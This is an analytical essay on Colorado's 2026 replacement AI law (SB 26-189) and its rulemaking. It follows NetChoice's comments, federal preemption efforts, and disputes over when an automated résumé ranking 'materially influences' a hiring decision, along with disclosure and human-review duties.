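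President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Marmor and colleagues write that the order singled out the Colorado act as "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. It also set up the Justice Department task force for such challenges. NetChoice applauded the order, saying that the federal government was the right regulator for "interstate commerce like AI tools". The order could not cancel Colorado's law, since a president cannot repeal a state statute. Its clearest effect on Colorado was the Justice Department's entry into xAI's lawsuit four months later.

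### Why NetChoice told the FTC that guidance was not enough

The order also instructed the FTC to explain when federal law displaces state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The theory was that a company making such changes would deceive its customers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. On July 1, 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement that mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

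NetChoice supported the goal but told the FTC that the method would not work. A policy statement does not have the force of law, so it cannot bind courts or override a state statute. Section 5 has no clause expressly displacing state law, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. A company that broke a state law in reliance on the statement would therefore have no real defense, but if it obeyed the state law, it might face action from the FTC. NetChoice added that even the Justice Department had not argued preemption against Colorado.

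This analysis is sound, and NetChoice deserves credit for giving it to an administration it supports. NetChoice was similarly consistent about the First Amendment, warning that the FTC would violate *Moody* if it policed the "ideological objectives" behind a model's outputs. NetChoice also asked the commission to protect companies that comply with state laws in good faith, and to send Congress a report recommending an express preemption clause.

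Despite opposing the Colorado act, NetChoice later recommended much the same division of work between developers and deployers in its comment to the FTC. NetChoice said that the company dealing with the public should make disclosures to the public, and that the developer should inform that company through technical documentation. The Colorado act went further by making the documentation mandatory and adding other duties.

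### Weiser's condition

Weiser does not oppose preemption in principle. While the executive order was still a draft, he told congressional leaders in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment* that a "robust and protective" federal law could appropriately displace state rules if state attorneys general could enforce it. He repeated his earlier worry about a patchwork and gave the costs of Colorado's own law as an example. He rejected a broad moratorium without a federal standard, which he said could give companies immunity for harm done with AI. He also threatened to sue if the administration withheld funds from Colorado over the act.

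Weiser and NetChoice therefore disagree mostly about the order of events. NetChoice wanted Congress to suspend state laws first and write a national standard during the pause, but Weiser wanted the standard first. If Congress never agreed on one, NetChoice's plan would leave people turned down by an algorithm with only existing law to rely on for as long as the pause lasted, while Weiser's would leave companies dealing with different state laws. Weiser had good reason for caution, since the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws whether or not Congress replaced them.

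Congress has so far given neither of them what they wanted. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, which NetChoice praised as a plan to "win the future", according to MLex's *NetChoice says Trump's AI framework will help US 'win the future'* (2026). Jenner & Block noted in late April that efforts to preempt state laws through Congress had not succeeded, and NetChoice was still asking for a statute at the end of July. States were still making their own AI rules in October. Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, Mills reported, and Colorado went ahead with the rules for its replacement law.

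## The 2026 replacement law and NetChoice's comments on its rules

Senator Rodriguez introduced the replacement law, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, four days after a magistrate judge paused xAI's lawsuit. The bill followed discussions in an AI policy working group that Governor Polis had convened. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

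The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness against the bill at the Senate hearing on May 5. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Colorado Technology Association supported it, though the technology association had opposed Rodriguez's rewrite a year earlier. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and a local of the communications workers' union asked for amendments. Berrick Abramson, who had facilitated the working group, testified as a neutral witness. NetChoice is not on the list, although the committee also took written testimony. NetChoice's later comments on the rules do not show whether it had supported the bill.

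The bill also settled the liability dispute that had ended the August 2025 talks. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a court hearing a discrimination claim divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their shares. The law creates no new joint and several liability. A developer would not be liable under this provision if an employer used its ranking tool in a way the developer had never intended or advertised.

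### What the law dropped and what it requires

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover, and legal services are no longer on the list of covered decisions. Existing discrimination law still applies.

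The law's remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. The developer of a résumé-ranking tool must give employers documentation on its intended and harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and how people should monitor it and review its results. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, though a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how to get more information. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

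Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. He had called policing so many deployers a massive challenge, but the legislature gave his office very little money to do it. The office received $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

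All of this applies only if the tool materially influences a consequential decision. Under the statute, the tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

### The comments of July 13

The legislature told Weiser to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and allowed him to clarify the term "materially influence." His office, the Colorado Department of Law, issued questions for the public in its *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) and took informal comments until July 13.

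NetChoice (2026) filed on the last day, in a letter that Hedger signed. It offered what it called "principles-level recommendations" and did not attack the new law as a whole. It promised more detailed comments once the department had published draft rules. It is unclear whether NetChoice filed those comments or spoke at the public hearing on October 26.

The consumer groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed on the same day and wanted much the opposite. They argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) that legislators had already eased the burden on business and that the department should read the remaining consumer rights broadly.

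The department published draft rules on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6. The fullest available account of the interim draft is *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections to parts of it.

### When does a ranking influence a decision?

NetChoice's most important request was that the term "materially influence" apply only when a decision-maker "substantially relies" on an output, not whenever an output is present somewhere in a workflow. It suggested two indicators of reliance: whether someone had designed and documented the output for that specific decision, and whether the outcome would plausibly have been different without it.

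Suppose the Denver employer again receives 500 applications for one job, and its software ranks the applicants from best match to worst. A recruiter skims the list, opens about 60 résumés, mostly near the top, and chooses 20 people to interview. The recruiter rejects the 40th applicant after reading their résumé, while nobody opens the 300th applicant's résumé.

Under the statute's wording, the employer would probably owe both applicants an explanation. The ranking largely determined which résumés the recruiter opened, so it was more than trivial for the applicant in 300th place. The 40th-place applicant's case is closer, because the recruiter did read that résumé. But the recruiter could see the low rank while reading, and a factor can be more than trivial without being the main one.

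The applicant in 40th place would probably get nothing on NetChoice's reading, because the recruiter relied on the résumé. The employer could try the same argument about the applicant in 300th place, saying that the ranking only set the order of reading. NetChoice's own indicators make that argument difficult, because the developer designed the tool to rank applicants and an alphabetical list might have put that applicant's résumé in front of the recruiter. NetChoice's request is therefore narrower than the statute, but its indicators would still cover some applicants whom a human never considered.

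The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two standards. Both start from the same presumption. A ranking materially influences a decision if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker sees it or uses it to screen information before or while deciding, and the result is consistent with it. The employer can then present evidence to the contrary. The standards differ in what the employer has to show:

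- **Trivial impact.** The employer must show that the ranking had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact or played no part in the decision. One way is to prove that the recruiter recorded a judgment before seeing the ranking. The recruiter in the example saw the ranking first, so both applicants would probably remain covered.
- **Substantial factor.** The employer must show that the ranking was not a substantial factor. It can do so if the recruiter understood the job, had authority to decide, and independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result. That would probably remove the applicant in 40th place from the law. The applicant in 300th place would stay covered, because the recruiter reviewed nothing else about that person.

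Byte Back (2026), a blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell, concluded that the substantial-factor standard would make it easier for companies to argue that their tools fall outside the law. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says the choice would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are regulated.

Crenshaw reports that the October draft adopted the substantial-factor standard. This gave NetChoice much of what it had asked for, but it does not show that NetChoice caused the change. CCIA (2026) had also asked the department to tighten the test, pointing to California's rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* (2026) made a similar complaint about breadth. California's rules may also have been a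 model. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a human counts as involved under those rules only if that person can interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's substantial-factor standard uses much the same considerations.

It is also an awkward reading of the statute. Legislators had replaced "substantial factor" with "non-de minimis factor", yet the standard treats any factor that is not substantial as de minimis. It could cover less than the original act, which included any output that assisted in such a decision and could alter the outcome. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay had asked the department to keep the statutory definition and to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a company.

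The Chamber still objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that it would apply merely because a reviewer agreed with the software, even if the reviewer reached that view independently. That fairly describes how the presumption first applies, but the employer can rebut it with evidence of the independent review. Since only the employer knows how its recruiter worked, it makes sense to ask the employer for that evidence.

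### Definitions and federal credit law

NetChoice warned that, read literally, the law's definition of automated decision-making technology could cover calendars, search functions, tutoring services and fitness wearables. It quoted only part of the definition, which also requires that the output help someone make a decision about an individual. The law's duties apply only to consequential decisions, so they would apply to a fitness wearable only in cases such as an insurer using its output to set someone's premium. The Colorado General Assembly also expressly excluded routine scheduling, classroom personalization and search. NetChoice's request for worked examples was more useful, because the exclusions contain vague terms such as "narrow procedural tasks".

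NetChoice also wanted the rules to follow laws that companies already know. It named the Colorado Privacy Act and two federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they refused someone credit, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to notify people when they act against them because of a consumer report, such as a credit report or background check. NetChoice asked the department to exempt companies from additional regulation where they already complied with such a law.

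Under the statute, a lender can send one notice instead of two only if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* is more lenient. It would let a company rely on either type of federal notice if the company added instructions for getting more information and an explanation of the person's rights. The company would not have to add the description Colorado requires of the decision and the software's role.

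The draft would also extend this option to employers, although the statute's clause mentions only creditors. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software and consumer reports to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer sends the other 77 their federal notices with Colorado's additions and does not have to give them a separate disclosure. This is a partial success for NetChoice's position but not an exemption, because applicants keep their rights to correction and human review.

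A full exemption would have allowed notices that didn't mention AI, because the federal laws are, as NetChoice observed, "agnostic" about whether AI played a role. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay opposed lower standards for particular sectors. Like NetChoice, they wanted the rules to refer to existing law, but as additional protection for consumers, while NetChoice wanted compliance with existing law to replace some of Colorado's requirements.

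### Who counts as a developer?

NetChoice argued that the developer of a general-purpose model should not become responsible because a customer independently sets it up to screen job applicants. The statute already provides most of this protection. It requires a developer to provide documentation only for uses for which it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology. It also excludes a chatbot that answers questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its content in them.

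That exclusion also resolves xAI's objection to the original act's exemption for chatbots, because the new condition depends on how customers use an answer, regardless of its content.

The August draft added "midstream developers", companies that build someone else's covered technology into their own product. They would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. In the Colorado Department of Law's example, a company builds an application on third-party language models and must collect this documentation "to the extent possible". The example does not address the case that worried NetChoice, in which the model's maker never offered the model for consequential decisions and so may have no duty to produce any documentation.

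### How much must a company explain?

NetChoice wanted disclosures to "explain decisions, not expose systems". It asked the department to confirm that companies need not reveal trade secrets or model weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training. The statute already protected trade secrets if the company tells the applicant it is withholding something. The August draft repeated that protection but would require developers to cite a legal basis for withholding information and to find another way to supply what employers need.

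The Colorado Department of Law's August draft goes well beyond NetChoice's request on what explanations must contain. The statute requires a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role. The draft adds the principal reasons for the decision, which the original act had also required. If a score was one of those reasons, the employer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. On request, the employer would also have to name each source of personal data. An employer that could not explain how the software had influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

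These additions are closer to what EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wanted. They argued that people cannot correct wrong data without seeing the specific data used, and the right to correction would do little without that access. Crenshaw said the October draft still required companies to name their sources, as if they knew where their vendors' data came from. He asked for categories such as "public records" instead. His objection is stronger for data that has passed through several brokers than for data an employer bought directly.

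NetChoice also asked the department to limit disclosures to "factual and uncontroversial" content, warning that anything more would face stricter review under the First Amendment. An applicant's score and the reasons for a rejection should usually qualify as factual.

### Human review and the single notice

NetChoice asked the department to keep human review flexible and to consider the number of decisions, the company's size, the cost, the availability of reviewers and the nature of the decision. The August draft's factors include the company's size and capacity, the cost, the availability of reviewers, the harm to the person and whether the company can reverse it.

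The department did not follow NetChoice on two other points. NetChoice opposed uniform deadlines, but the draft would give every company 45 days to complete a review. NetChoice also argued that reviewers should not have to audit the software, but the draft might require them to if an applicant's complaint suggested that the software had malfunctioned. The draft would also bar reviewers from using automated decision-making technology to help them, and would require a company that refused a review to prove that the review was not commercially reasonable.

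If 100 of the 480 rejected applicants asked for a review, the Denver employer would therefore need people to carry out 100 reviews in six weeks, or specific evidence that this was unreasonable. NetChoice warned that too much human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good software reduces. This is a reasonable concern about routine decisions, but the right to human review applies only when someone requests it after an unfavorable decision.

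Crenshaw still found the October draft too prescriptive, writing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This understates the statute, which also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. But it sets no deadline and does not ban software from assisting.

In its last request on the law, NetChoice said that "one notice should suffice" before a company uses the technology, and asked that companies be allowed to put it in their existing privacy notice. The statute already gave companies most of this by letting them post the notice publicly, although a paragraph deep in a privacy policy might not be "prominent". The August draft did not settle the question. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wanted a far more detailed notice, covering the weight given to each personal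 characteristic, the training data and the testing procedures.

The Colorado Department of Law moved away from NetChoice's preference on notices after a rejection. Its August draft would require an employer to notify a rejected applicant through two channels if it has contact details for both. If all 480 rejected applicants had given both an email and a postal address, the employer would send 960 messages.

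The consumer groups also did not get some of their main requests. They wanted the department to require risk assessments before companies use the technology, but legislators had just removed a similar requirement for impact assessments, and the August draft did not restore it. They also asked for an end date for the 60-day period to fix violations, although the statute already ends it in 2030.

### The October hearing

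By the time of the hearing on October 26, business groups from technology, banking and other industries had asked Weiser to revise the rules, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. NetChoice had not asked for more time in its July comments. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

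Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and he pointed out that this offer would not bind it later. He expected the final rules shortly before January 1, 2027. Davis Polk says the law will take effect on that date only if the attorney general has finished the rules. The statute contains no such condition, and Byte Back advises businesses that the law's core duties will apply whether or not the rules are finished.
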